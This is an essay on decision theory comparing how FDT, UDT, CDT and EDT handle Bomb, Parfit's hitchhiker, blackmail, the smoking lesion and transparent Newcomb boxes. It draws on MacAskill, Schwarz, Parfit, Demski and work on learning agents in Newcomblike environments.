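Bentham's Bulldog describes a case in which nearly everyone who follows FDT ends up cutting off a leg. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each person to find out whether, thirty years after waking, they would painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. He wakes only the people he expects to do it, and he is right 99.9% of the time. Being awake is very good for them.

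Let $W$ be the value of waking up and $K$ the harm of losing the leg. Someone who would cut off her leg gets $0.999(W - K)$ on average, and someone who would keep it gets $0.001W$. Cutting it off is the better policy unless losing the leg would cancel about 99.9% of the good of being awake. But when the thirty years are up, cutting it off loses her $K$ and gains her nothing. Bentham's Bulldog says it makes no sense to cut off a leg to make waking more likely when you are already awake.

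Out of a thousand people who would cut, 999 wake up and lose a leg, while only one in a thousand of those who wouldn't cut wakes up, keeping both legs. The people who lose a leg have probably had thirty years awake because of their policy. In Bomb, only one follower of FDT in a trillion trillion ever faces the bomb, and she gains nothing from her policy. Both choices violate Guaranteed Payoffs, but losing the leg looks more like giving something up in return for a benefit already received, and the dispute is over whether there is any reason to do that.

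Schwarz had already described similar cases in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one, a blackmailer wants a single dollar to keep quiet about something that would ruin the agent. Under FDT, she should refuse, because he would probably have left her alone if she were the type to refuse. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane, since she can no longer choose to avoid the blackmail. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

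Another of his cases, Procreation, doesn't involve a predictor. The agent knows that having children would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, she might well not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT she should have children. A follower of CDT with the same father remains childless and happy.

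A defender of FDT can object that this comparison is unfair, because both agents owe their existence to a father who followed FDT. If each agent's father had followed the agent's own theory, most of the CDT followers would never have been born. But Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in Procreation. The agent in his story makes herself miserable for the sake of an existence she already has. Her father also wasn't responding to a forecast of her choice, so she can't claim to be keeping her side of a bargain.

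### Is the agent with the note too rare to matter?

A defender of FDT can reply that MacAskill judges the theory by the one case in a trillion trillion where it fails. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes a comment by Vaniver, who edited a related paper on FDT. Vaniver compares MacAskill to someone who calls the passengers on a crashed plane morons for boarding it, instead of judging them by what they knew when they boarded. Demski compares the agent to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then complains that the bet was irrational.

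But the agent in Bomb reads the note *before* she chooses, whereas the passengers couldn't have known that their plane would crash, and the gambler has already placed his bet. She is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that this plane will crash and boards anyway because boarding planes is a good policy. Bentham's Bulldog says the rarity of the case doesn't matter, because it is still crazy to burn to death for nothing.

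Because the loss is rare, the policy does little harm on average. The rarity also makes the note strong evidence about which box the agent will take. If she once thought she was equally likely to take either box, she should now be almost certain that she will take Right. But rarity can't be the main defence of FDT, because FDT gives the same advice in the leg case, where the loss is common.

Vaniver has an example of this too, in a comment on MacAskill's critique. A predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, staking $2 against the agent's $1. Whoever loses can back out. The predictor pays up only if he expects that the agent would have paid if she had lost. If she would pay, the bet is worth

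$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 0.50$$

dollars to her. Now suppose she calls heads and the coin lands tails. Guaranteed Payoffs tells her to keep her dollar. But if she is the sort of person who would keep it, the predictor won't pay when she wins, and the bet is worth nothing. She loses half the time, so nobody can dismiss the losing case as a freak. A supporter of Guaranteed Payoffs can accept these figures and still say that she has no reason to hand over the dollar once she has lost.

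### Might she be the simulated agent?

Another reply is that the agent has something to gain by taking Left. The predictor simulated someone reading the same note, so the agent can't tell from the note whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, taking Left makes the predictor leave the real Left box empty, which saves the real person $100. A commenter on MacAskill's critique argues that she should take Left because she is almost certainly a simulation.

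This is correct only for an agent who takes Left. Suppose we count the simulated agent and the real one equally whenever both read the note. If they take Left, the simulated agent always reads it and the real one reads it once in $10^{24}$ times, so a reader is almost certainly simulated. If they take Right, both nearly always read it, so a reader is about equally likely to be simulated or real. CDT then supports whichever choice the agent expects to make, provided that she cares about the real person. If she expects to take Left, taking it almost certainly won't kill her. If she expects to take Right, there is a 50% chance that taking Left would kill her, and she would be risking death to save someone else $100.

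The reply also assumes that she would care about someone else. Another commenter on MacAskill's critique imagines an agent who cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulated agent, she will vanish as soon as she has chosen, so her choice can't make her better or worse off. If she is the real one, taking Left will burn her to death. So she should take Right. The commenter notes that UDT can't represent these desires, because it values whole histories of the world and has no way to mark one person in them as "me". UDT therefore treats an agent as if she cared about all her copies. The commenter says that may suit a machine whose goals we can choose, but humans may be selfish in this way.

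Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point about self-interest, and adds that we can stipulate that the simulated agent isn't conscious. The real agent would then know that she is real, because she is conscious. A defender could say that an accurate simulation would also conclude that it was real, and be wrong. But FDT's recommendation doesn't depend on the agent doubting whether she is real. A predictor could work out the result of her reasoning without creating anyone who might wonder whether she was simulated, and FDT would still recommend Left because the forecast would depend on her procedure.

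Some defenders say that the situation in the story may not be real. A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* thinks Bomb misleads people because they assume the situation actually happens. In UDT, a policy has to specify an act even for situations that never happen, because a predictor may consider what the agent would do in them. If the agent would take Left, the scene with the note is almost always something the predictor merely considered. Another commenter asks what the thought experiment could be about if the scene isn't real, and says that whatever is happening to an agent must be possible. Schwarz replies similarly to a reader who suggests that the victim of blackmail may be merely hypothetical. He says he is sure that he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical. It makes sense to ask what an agent would do if she read the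 note, even if she never will, but MacAskill is asking about an agent who has read it.

### Should we judge the policy?

All these replies depend on the claim that we should judge the agent's policy rather than her act. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues for this in general terms. An agent who chooses a policy can always pick "after each observation, do what then looks best", so she never does worse than someone who decides after looking. She sometimes does better, because someone who decides after looking can't always do what her policy would have them do.

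This is true if we measure how well the agents do from the start, before either has observed anything. After they read the note, the agent who decides by looking loses $100 and the other dies. MacAskill doesn't find it compelling to assess an agent by how she does in possible worlds she isn't in. He adds that CDT and EDT could also do well by that measure, depending on which possible worlds we include.

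*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) identifies the step that produces FDT's answer. To act as she would ideally have committed herself to act, an agent must choose a rule for deciding instead of a single act, and she must ignore her observations when she scores the rules. Choosing a rule isn't enough in Bomb, because if she still takes the note into account, the rule "take Left" means death just as surely as the act does. The paper calls ignoring observations in this way *updatelessness*, and describes FDT as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality. On this analysis, someone could accept that her reasoning fixes the forecast in Newcomb's problem, take only the opaque box, and still believe the note in Bomb and take Right. Bomb therefore counts against updatelessness, and against UDT as much as FDT, but it doesn't show that one-boxing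 is wrong.

Demski describes the disagreement with a single-player game tree. FDT recommends the strategy with the highest average payoff from the start of the tree. CDT also requires the strategy to be best from every later point the player might reach. In most single-player games, a strategy that is best from the start is also best from any later point the player has a chance of reaching. The two requirements conflict in Bomb because the predictor moves first and responds to what she would do later. Demski thinks we should drop the second requirement. MacAskill's principle amounts to keeping it, at least when the agent knows exactly what each act will lead to.

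Following it can lead to worse outcomes even without a nearly perfect predictor. Another commenter on MacAskill's critique considers a person who may have to answer questions about a crime. If she is innocent, she does best to say so, but if she is guilty, she would rather stay silent than lie or confess. If she stays silent only when she is guilty, people can infer her guilt from her silence. To prevent this, she must also stay silent when she is innocent, which looks like a pointless loss to anyone who considers only the innocent case. CDT can recommend staying silent when innocent if people will remember her silence and she expects more questions. If nobody will ever question her again, CDT recommends that she say she is innocent.

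### A theory of commitment?

On the commitment reading, FDT need not conflict with CDT or EDT, because it leaves to them the question of which act is rational. The agent is supposed to make one general commitment, as early as she can, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. If she then faces the bomb, she can admit that taking Left is irrational and still take it, as someone might keep a promise despite terrible consequences.

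MacAskill also thinks that FDT is "not playing the same game" as its rivals. In chess, a player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she will play badly if she thinks only about checkmate. She needs rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early on. MacAskill similarly distinguishes a standard for judging which acts are right from a procedure for making decisions. He takes CDT and EDT to be standards for acts, and says that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue as if they were looking for the best procedure. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts the distinction but says it doesn't matter, because the point of FDT is to get an agent the most utility over her lifetime.

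If FDT doesn't compete with CDT, each side loses an argument. Bomb isn't a counterexample to FDT, because FDT doesn't imply that taking Left is the rational act. The one-boxers' riches are also no longer evidence against CDT, which isn't a theory of what it's best to have committed to. Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't accept that the two don't compete, since they offer FDT as a theory of rational choice. Demski doesn't accept it either, because he thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should take the best actions. In his view, distinguishing these levels makes the argument for FDT clearer but doesn't block it.

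The two theories also still differ on when a commitment is worth making. A follower of CDT would pay almost $100 to bind herself to taking Left if the predictor had not yet made his forecast, but nothing once he had. MacAskill's predictor is long dead, so he may have made his forecast before the agent could commit to anything. Under FDT, she should take Left even if she never made a commitment and first heard of the predictor from his note. Under CDT, she should take Right, and if she were considering the sweeping commitment that morning, she should exclude forecasts already made. So the commitment reading removes the conflict only for agents who commit before the forecast.

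### Who is being treated unfairly?

The predictor in Bomb responds only to the choice he forecasts, so he doesn't penalize anyone for her theory. Any unfairness must come from how we compare the agents. Imagine a trillion trillion people who would take Left whatever they read, and as many who would take Right if there were a bomb and Left if there weren't. On average, they fare as follows:

| | Would take Left regardless | Would take Right if there is a bomb |
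|---|---|---|
| No bomb | All but one, who lose nothing | One, who loses nothing |
| Bomb | One, who dies | All but one, who lose $100 each |

A follower of FDT can object that MacAskill looks only at the bottom row, which contains one person from the left column and almost everyone from the right. If an experimenter put every follower of FDT in front of a bomb, they would all die, but the predictor would then be wrong about all of them, which contradicts the story. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* explains FDT's apparent irrationality "in the odd branch" by arguing that predictors who make such forecasts turn a decision problem into a game. A bomb that a predictor plants only for people who will pay does resemble extortion.

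People who take Right can make the opposite complaint. Nearly all of them pay $100 that the others don't, but each of them has a bomb in front of her. Anyone who says she threw away $100 is comparing her with people whose boxes are empty. Rachel makes the same complaint in Joyce's dialogue when Irene asks her why she isn't rich.

Critics of CDT who count the average winnings against two-boxers should therefore count them in favour of FDT in Bomb. Those who judge Bomb by the bottom row alone should let two-boxers in Newcomb's problem compare themselves only with people whose boxes have the same contents. A follower of CDT can easily do this. A follower of EDT can use the averages in Newcomb's problem and a single row in Bomb, because the agent in Bomb knows which row she is in, as in Schwarz's pension case.

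That knowledge makes Bomb a harder case for FDT than Newcomb's problem is for CDT. Rachel's critics and defenders disagree about whether she could have had the million. But defenders of CDT and EDT agree that the agent who took Left could have lived by paying $100, so on either view her death counts against her choice. The only defense of that choice is that it followed from an excellent policy, one we would have good reason to choose for her before the forecast.

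Suppose, though, that a friend who has also read the note is standing beside her as she reaches for Left. The friend can't change what is in the box. It is hard to believe that the friend should let her go ahead. A follower of FDT would answer that if such a friend were always there to stop her, the predictor would have foreseen it, so she would nearly always find a bomb in the box and have to pay the $100.

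## Parfit's hitchhiker and blackmail: penalties set by people with interests of their own

MacAskill gives his long-dead predictor no reason for planting bombs, and Newcomb's predictor has no obvious reason to give away a million dollars. When an agent does badly in such a problem, a reader may suspect that whoever wrote it chose the rules to make her lose. This is harder to suspect when the agent is dealing with an ordinary person who wants something, such as a driver who wants to be paid for giving her a lift.

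### A ride out of the desert

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He promises the only other driver, a stranger, a large reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they arrive. He is a hopeless liar, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

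Parfit argues that the hitchhiker can't simply decide to keep the promise, even though deciding to would get him home, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. The hitchhiker knows he will have nothing to gain by paying when the time comes.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a deadlier version, which decision theorists call Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to town only if she expects the agent to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Their driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, but a less perceptive one will do. Suppose she is right about 90% of the people who would pay and 90% of those who wouldn't:

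| | Driver is right (90%) | Driver is wrong (10%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay in town | Rescued, pays $1,000 | Dies | $100,900 |
| Would not pay | Dies | Rescued for free | $900,000 |

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as the open account on the cliff. People who would pay the driver do better than people who wouldn't, as long as the driver correctly predicts whether they would pay more than about 50.03% of the time.

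An agent who follows CDT nevertheless refuses to pay once she is in town, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. An agent who follows EDT also refuses, because she already knows she is safe, so paying would give her no further good news and would cost her $1,000. Agents who follow FDT or UDT pay, because people with a policy of paying usually reach town.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people who would take both transparent boxes think the hitchhiker should pay, although the two problems are equivalent. They suggest this is because people picture the money left in the box in one case and death in the desert in the other, or because cheating someone who saved your life feels like a betrayal. To keep morality out of the comparison, we can assume that the agent cares only about her own welfare and that nobody will find out what she did.

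The driver only wants to be paid for her trouble, as Yudkowsky said of a similar driver. Suppose the detour costs her $200 in petrol and time. She gains $800 from a passenger who pays and loses $200 on one who doesn't, so she should stop for anyone she thinks is more than 20% likely to pay. She would follow this rule even if she had never heard of decision theory. She would stop for a follower of CDT if she expected him to pay out of habit, but not for a follower of FDT if she was sure he would forget.

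So the refuser can't say that the driver set out to punish her for reasoning well. But she can still complain about her options, as Rachel did. Most people who wouldn't pay never reach the town, so they never make the choice that critics hold against them. Among those who do reach it, those who keep their money are $1,000 richer than those who pay. The driver's motive doesn't affect this argument, because the sums would be the same if a malicious predictor followed the driver's rule for fun.

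Self-interest doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Suppose the driver has noticed that economists seldom pay, and drives past every economist she meets. This may save her money, but an economist who would have paid dies because of what other economists do. A gifted liar gets a ride without paying. The driver's motive hasn't changed, but the payoffs now depend partly on things other than whether the passenger would pay.

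### Making oneself irrational

Parfit discusses these cases as a possible objection to the Self-interest Theory, the view that it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. People who always follow the theory end up stranded in the desert. Parfit denies that this refutes the theory, because the theory also applies to acts that change a person's character. If the stranded traveller could have made himself trustworthy before the journey, then under the theory he should have done so. Parfit compares the theory to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate and can't be blamed if the patient stays where he is and dies.

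A follower of CDT can say the same. If our 90% accurate driver could detect the change, becoming trustworthy would reduce the agent's average loss from $900,000 to $100,900, so she would give up as much as $799,100 for it. Yet Parfit doesn't think this would make paying the driver rational. He thinks it can be rational to cause yourself to act irrationally, and calls the result *rational irrationality*.

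Parfit's main example is an armed robbery, based on Schelling's work. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he doesn't. If the man obeys, the robber may kill them all anyway, because they could describe his car to the police. The man has a drug that will make him briefly insane. He takes it and begs the robber to kill the children he loves. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only leave. Parfit says that any plausible theory would recommend taking the drug, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

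The comparison with the doctor doesn't help a traveller who has no drug to take and first thinks about the problem after his car has stopped. Parfit acknowledges that some people may be unable to change either their dispositions or their beliefs about rationality, and that believing the Self-interest Theory is then bad for them. Yudkowsky and Soares object to CDT because, by its own standards, its followers should replace it.

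Parfit has a general answer to such arguments. Suppose the Self-interest Theory implies that we should make ourselves believe that keeping costly promises is rational. If the theory is true, that belief is false, however useful. If the theory is false, its recommendation doesn't support the belief. Similarly, FDT can't be shown to be correct by the fact that CDT would recommend becoming a follower of FDT. But Yudkowsky and Soares also argue directly from how well followers of FDT do on average, and Parfit's answer doesn't apply to that argument.

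### Gauthier's coconut

The philosopher David Gauthier held that it is rational to act on a disposition if having it benefits you. On this view, a trustworthy hitchhiker who pays the driver acts rationally, even though paying is worse for her. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) traces how Gauthier revised the view in response to examples and argues that no version of it works.

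In the most important example, two people who can't deceive each other live on a desert island. One has a bomb and becomes a *threat-fulfiller*, someone who carries out her threats even when doing so is worse for her. The other makes himself a *threat-ignorer* to avoid becoming her slave. She should then have no reason to threaten him, but in a momentary lapse she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. If he acts on his disposition, he will refuse, and she will kill them both.

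At first, Gauthier accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational, because the man had good reason to acquire the disposition. Later he required that the man still have reason to believe that acquiring it had made his life go better. But we can add that the disposition once saved the man's life, so he has benefited from it overall, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Under Gauthier's second version, it is still rational for him to keep the coconut and die. Parfit suggests a third version, in which acting on a disposition is rational only if it benefits you to have it *now*.

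| When acting on a disposition is rational | Hitchhiker in town | Coconut, no past benefit | Coconut, disposition once saved his life |
|---|---|---|---|
| You had good reason to acquire it | Pay | Die | Die |
| Acquiring it has made your life better overall | Pay | Hand it over | Die |
| Having it benefits you now | Keep the money | Hand it over | Hand it over |

The third version yields sensible advice about the coconut, but it no longer supports keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits the hitchhiker while the driver is deciding whether to give her a ride, but once they are in town, the hitchhiker would do better to stop being trustworthy for long enough to keep her $1,000. None of the versions implies both that the hitchhiker should pay the driver and that the islander should always save his life.

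Gauthier also argued that we can't consistently accept a policy and call the acts it requires irrational. He was discussing nuclear deterrence, where Lewis had said that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to retaliate. Parfit replies that such a policy requires only the intention or the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. Parfit seems right about the drugged man. Suppose the robber has seen him take the drug and knows what it does, and the man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them does nothing to protect his children, but Gauthier's view implies that it is rational.

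Calling payment a side effect is less natural in the desert case, because the driver is trying to predict the payment itself. A driver who predicts well won't be satisfied with an intention to pay that the agent will abandon in town. But the payment comes too late to cause the rescue, so Parfit can still call it irrational.

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* remarks that FDT closely resembles Gauthier's proposal. The two differ over the manuscripts. The robber's decision doesn't depend on a forecast of whether the man will burn them, so FDT gives the man no reason to burn them. But if the threat-fulfiller almost never threatens people who would ignore her, then under FDT the person she threatens should keep the coconut and die, just as an agent should take the box with the bomb.

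### Blackmail, where refusing protects the agent

An agent who would pay does better in the desert but worse under blackmail. In an example from *On Functional Decision Theory*, Stormy has discovered Donald's indiscretion and could demand money to keep quiet. If he refuses and reports her, his secret comes out and everyone learns that she is a blackmailer. He would rather pay than have that happen, so if she expects him to act on that preference, she has reason to blackmail him. If she expects him to refuse anyway, she does better to leave him alone.

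Once Stormy has made her demand, CDT and EDT tell Donald to pay. Whether refusing is the better policy depends on how well she can judge whether he would pay. Suppose she wants $10,000 and exposure would cost him $100,000. If she is right 99% of the time, people who would pay lose $9,900 on average, while people who would refuse lose $1,000. If she is right only 90% of the time, people who would pay lose $9,000 on average, while people who would refuse lose $10,000.

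If the demand is $c$ and exposure costs $X$, refusing is the better policy when Stormy's accuracy $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{X}{X + c}.$$

With these sums, she must be right more than 90.9% of the time. The driver only had to do slightly better than chance, because people who would pay her risk a little to avoid a great loss, while people who would refuse Stormy risk a great loss to save a little. The difference is especially large in Schwarz's other version, where the blackmailer asks for only $1. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million. Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable, but if that means one mistake in a thousand, even a follower of UDT should pay the dollar.

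When Stormy predicts people's responses accurately enough, followers of CDT and EDT can complain that she spares people who would irrationally ruin themselves. She does, but only because threatening such people is bad for her. Blackmail is unfair in the everyday sense, and Donald can justly resent it, but it is still fair to compare him with someone who has an equally embarrassing secret and would refuse to pay.

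Schwarz has a better defence of CDT. Suppose Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and Stormy than give in. CDT then tells him to refuse, and if Stormy knows this, she will probably leave him alone. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT follower who cares about what happens to others. The poor record of selfish CDT followers among drivers and blackmailers may therefore count against their selfishness rather than their decision theory. This defence doesn't help a selfish Donald who already faces a demand, but Schwarz thinks he should pay.

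Refusing protects Donald only if Stormy adjusts her behaviour to his. If she sends the same demand to everyone whose secrets she knows, whatever they are likely to do, then even under FDT he should pay. Similarly, Parfit's threat-ignorer is safe from a threat-fulfiller who considers his disposition before she makes a threat. But if she has already made herself someone who threatens everybody, his disposition will get him killed. The threat-ignorer and the threat-fulfiller would each like the other to be the one who has to adapt.

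### Is the predictor another player?

In game theory, a *Stackelberg leader* commits to a move first, and a *follower* sees the move and responds in the way that is best for her. Macé suggests in a forum comment that we can interpret a perfect predictor as the follower and the agent as the leader, because the predictor acts before the agent does but responds to what the agent is going to do.

The 2026 defence of FDT that treats Bomb as a game develops a similar idea. It distinguishes predictors who forecast what an agent will do from those who forecast what she would do in a situation that may never arise. Newcomb's original predictor is of the first kind, while the driver is of the second, because she predicts what the agent would do in town and may leave the agent in the desert. The paper argues that a predictor of the second kind is another player, like someone who proposes a fair split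 of a sum of money because she expects the other person to reject a greedy one.

The argument then recasts Bomb as an extortion:

1. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it.
2. If the company refuses, it suffers a large loss, but the criminal also loses, because he has wasted his effort and attracted the attention of the police.
3. He therefore forecasts the company's response before he attacks. If he expects it to pay, he encrypts the data and leaves a note. If he expects it to refuse, he doesn't bother.

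A company that would refuse is almost always safe, but once in a trillion trillion times the criminal misjudges it and the company loses its data. On this view, the rare loss comes with a good policy, and accepting such losses is normal in games.

The recasting adds a loss for the criminal if the company refuses. This gives him a reason to spare those who would refuse, which makes Bomb look less arbitrary. MacAskill's predictor has no such reason, because it loses nothing when someone takes the box with the bomb. The new story does show that a person could have a motive for following the predictor's rule, which matters if we want to know how often such cases might occur.

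Another claim in the 2026 argument is that we can always describe such a predictor as a player pursuing some goal. A description that fits every predictor can't show that a problem is fair. The sponsor on the cliff who gives a million dollars to every follower of FDT might simply like them. He would then be a player pursuing a goal, but his contest would still be rigged. The criminal is different because he wants money, and he would attack the same companies for the same reason whatever theory their managers followed.

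Calling Bomb a game doesn't settle what the agent should do either. A game theorist who requires each move to be the best one from that point on will say that Donald pays and that Stormy, foreseeing this, blackmails him. If Donald can visibly commit to refusing before Stormy decides, he does so and she leaves him alone. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Yudkowsky and Soares's work, a correspondent guesses that game theorists would get the right answer if such problems were specified in more detail. For blackmail, those details would have to include who can commit and who adapts to whom. A follower of FDT acts as if she had committed herself, while a follower of CDT asks whether she actually did. The 2026 defence concedes that its opponents judge the agent in the unlucky case while its supporters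 judge her policy, and it doesn't treat the word "rational" as deciding between them.

### Other drivers and a cautious car

People respond to one another's policies on ordinary roads too. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, imagine testing a self-driving car that randomly selects careful or more aggressive driving each day. Other drivers don't know which was selected, so they treat the car the same way on both kinds of day. Careful driving presumably does better in this test, because it prevents enough accidents to make up for the longer journeys. But if a manufacturer then sells many cars that always drive carefully, people will learn that these cars rarely take risks and will cut in front of them more often. Journeys will become longer still, and some of the safety benefit will disappear. Bell and colleagues cite reports of drivers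 bullying cautious self-driving cars.

The trial holds other drivers' expectations fixed, as a two-boxer holds the contents of the boxes fixed, but selling the cars changes those expectations. To model such situations, Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process*, in which the reward and what happens next can depend on the agent's policy as well as on the current situation and the agent's action. The model doesn't require other people to respond rationally, so it also covers drivers who cut in out of irritation. Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomblike, since most of what happens around a car depends only on what the car does.

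Some common learning methods do badly in these situations. In the paper's small version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes brings 5 points more than taking one under any fixed policy, but always taking one box earns 10 points and always taking both earns 5. A program that estimates the value of each act from experience, keeps trying both, and increasingly chooses the one with the higher estimate can settle only on taking both boxes.

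The car's manufacturer doesn't need FDT to avoid this mistake. Selling bolder cars would cause other drivers to behave differently, so CDT can recommend a bolder policy before the cars are on the road. The theories disagree about what a car should do once another driver has cut in front of it. Braking is safer at that point, although a known policy of not braking might have deterred that driver. As with blackmail, such a policy is worth having only if other drivers hardly ever misjudge it, because a single crash is far worse than many delays.

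## The smoking lesion and transparent boxes: agents who cannot be in the scenario

A scenario often includes facts about the agent, such as how people like her behave or how often they fall ill. Those facts may be false of anyone who follows a particular theory. If such a person seems to choose badly, the problem may be with the description of the scenario rather than her reasoning.

### A gene for smoking

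In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes lung cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. The agent prefers to smoke whether or not she will get cancer. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists the case, as "Fisher's smoking gene problem", among the well-known counterexamples to theories like EDT.

Suppose half the population has the lesion, everyone who has it gets cancer, and nobody else does. Suppose also that 90% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 10% of people without it, so 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and cancer is as bad as losing $1,000,000. On the usual reading, a follower of EDT values smoking at $1,000 − 0.9 × $1,000,000 = −$899,000 and abstaining at −$100,000, so she abstains. A follower of CDT smokes, because she can't change her genes and smoking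 leaves her $1,000 better off whether or not she has the lesion.

But these statistics can't hold if everyone follows the same theory and enjoys smoking equally:

| | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers with cancer | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scenario says | 90% | 10% | |
| Everyone follows CDT and smokes | 50% | There are no non-smokers | −$499,000 |
| Everyone follows EDT and abstains | There are no smokers | 50% | −$500,000 |

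In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski says that a follower of CDT who knows what she will do can't believe both that the statistics are true and that they apply to her. In a mixed population, they might be true of everyone except followers of CDT, who smoke whether or not they have the lesion.

The followers of EDT in the last row are $1,000 poorer because they abstained, falsely believing that smokers like them were much more likely to have the lesion. Critics could ask them why they aren't rich, but the loss may show only that someone misinformed them.

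### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT also argue that a self-aware follower would smoke. According to the *tickle defence*, the lesion has to influence her choice through something she can notice, such as a craving. Suppose 90% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they go on to smoke. Once she notices her craving, she should be 90% sure she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence about it. EDT now values smoking at −$899,000 and abstaining at −$900,000, so it recommends smoking, as CDT does.

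Ellery Eells developed a more elaborate version. According to *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, he held that EDT gives correct advice to an agent who monitors her own deliberation and knows her beliefs and desires. She works out which act looks best, notices that she is leaning towards it, and can treat that as further evidence about herself. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists what such a defence assumes. The agent's choices must depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and she must be sufficiently aware of all three. She may also believe that her choices sometimes fail to produce the chosen act.

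Fallenstein gives a version for AI systems. A program that knows its own utility function knows whether it values smoking. If it takes this into account, it chooses correctly in the smoking lesion, so Fallenstein has long been uncomfortable with using that problem as an argument against EDT.

The defence is a problem for anyone who favours EDT because its followers get rich in Newcomb's problem. If an agent can also infer the prediction from her own leanings, her choice gives her no further evidence about the opaque box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

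Lewis accepted that the tickle defence succeeds for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also cover "the partly rational agent", and that we can ask whether her decision methods will lead her to choose correctly.

This seems right for people, who often don't know why they want things. A smoker might belong to a mixed population whose members act on cravings they don't notice. As far as she can tell, the 90% figure may well be true of people like her. If she then follows EDT, she gives up a pleasure worth $1,000 with no benefit to her health, which counts against EDT as advice for her.

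Demski thinks Lewis is treating decision theory as a source of advice. Someone who designs an agent has no reason to make it lack self-knowledge. Demski adds that even agents who can't inspect their own desires should learn from experience how they behave, and thinks this is enough for the tickle defence. That reply works better for an agent who makes the same choice many times than for one who makes it once.

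### Boxes the agent can see into

In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees what both boxes hold before she chooses. The small box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large one if he expects that she would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. As with the open account on the cliff, followers of CDT and EDT take the extra money, and followers of UDT leave it if the large box is full. With a 99% accurate predictor, UDT's policy averages $990,010, and always taking both boxes averages $11,000.

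*Coherent Care* describes the agent as seeing a full large box, but then discusses her choice as if the box were empty. This suggests a different problem, in which the predictor fills the large box only if he expects that she would leave the small box even if she saw the large one empty. An agent who does see it empty can take the $1,000 in the small box or get nothing. Followers of CDT and EDT take the money, but followers of UDT leave it, because people who would leave it usually find a million dollars in the large box.

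This predictor's choice doesn't depend on what she does when the large box is full, so she should take both boxes in that case. Her policy averages 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990, compared with $11,000 for someone who always takes both boxes. If the predictor is infallible, she never sees an empty large box, so she can't be in the scenario as described, just as followers of CDT can't fit the statistics about smoking. Yet Demski considers the transparent boxes problem well defined and the smoking lesion somehow defective, and he wants a definition that explains the difference.

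### What the predictor has to forecast

Both versions with transparent boxes specify which observation the predictor considers. Some writers leave this out and say only that he fills the large box if he expects the agent to take one box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* shows that an agent could then decide to take one box if and only if the million is *missing*. She takes both boxes if the predictor fills the large one and only one box if he leaves it empty, so he is wrong whatever he does and can't be an accurate predictor.

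The vague rule also doesn't determine the outcome for an agent who takes one box only if the million is there. If the predictor fills the box, she takes only that one, and if he doesn't, she takes both, so either forecast would come true.

| The agent's policy | Large box, if he forecasts what she will do | Large box, if he forecasts what she would do on seeing it full |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one | Full | Full |
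| Always take both | Empty | Empty |
| Take one only if the large box is full | Full or empty | Full |
| Take one only if the large box is empty | No accurate forecast is possible | Empty |

One philosopher banned the policy in the last row. The paper on causal graphs instead proposes that accurate forecasts should depend on the agent's *decision rule*, her whole plan for responding to what she sees, and not on the act she performs. A forecast of her response to one particular observation is a special case. The rule exists before she looks, so the forecast can depend on the rule, and her act on the forecast, without a circle.

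The difficulty remains if we talk about correlation instead of causation. Suppose we stipulate only that the box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent takes one box and empty in 99% of the cases where she takes both. An agent with the policy in the last row still makes this false.

### Decision problems as functions

Demski thinks philosophers usually treat a decision problem as a *decision-point*, his term for an agent's beliefs and desires at one moment and the acts available to her. The smoker's beliefs are coherent, and so are those of someone looking at transparent boxes. We therefore can't tell from the decision-points alone that one of the scenarios is defective. We also need to know what happens when we put an agent into it.

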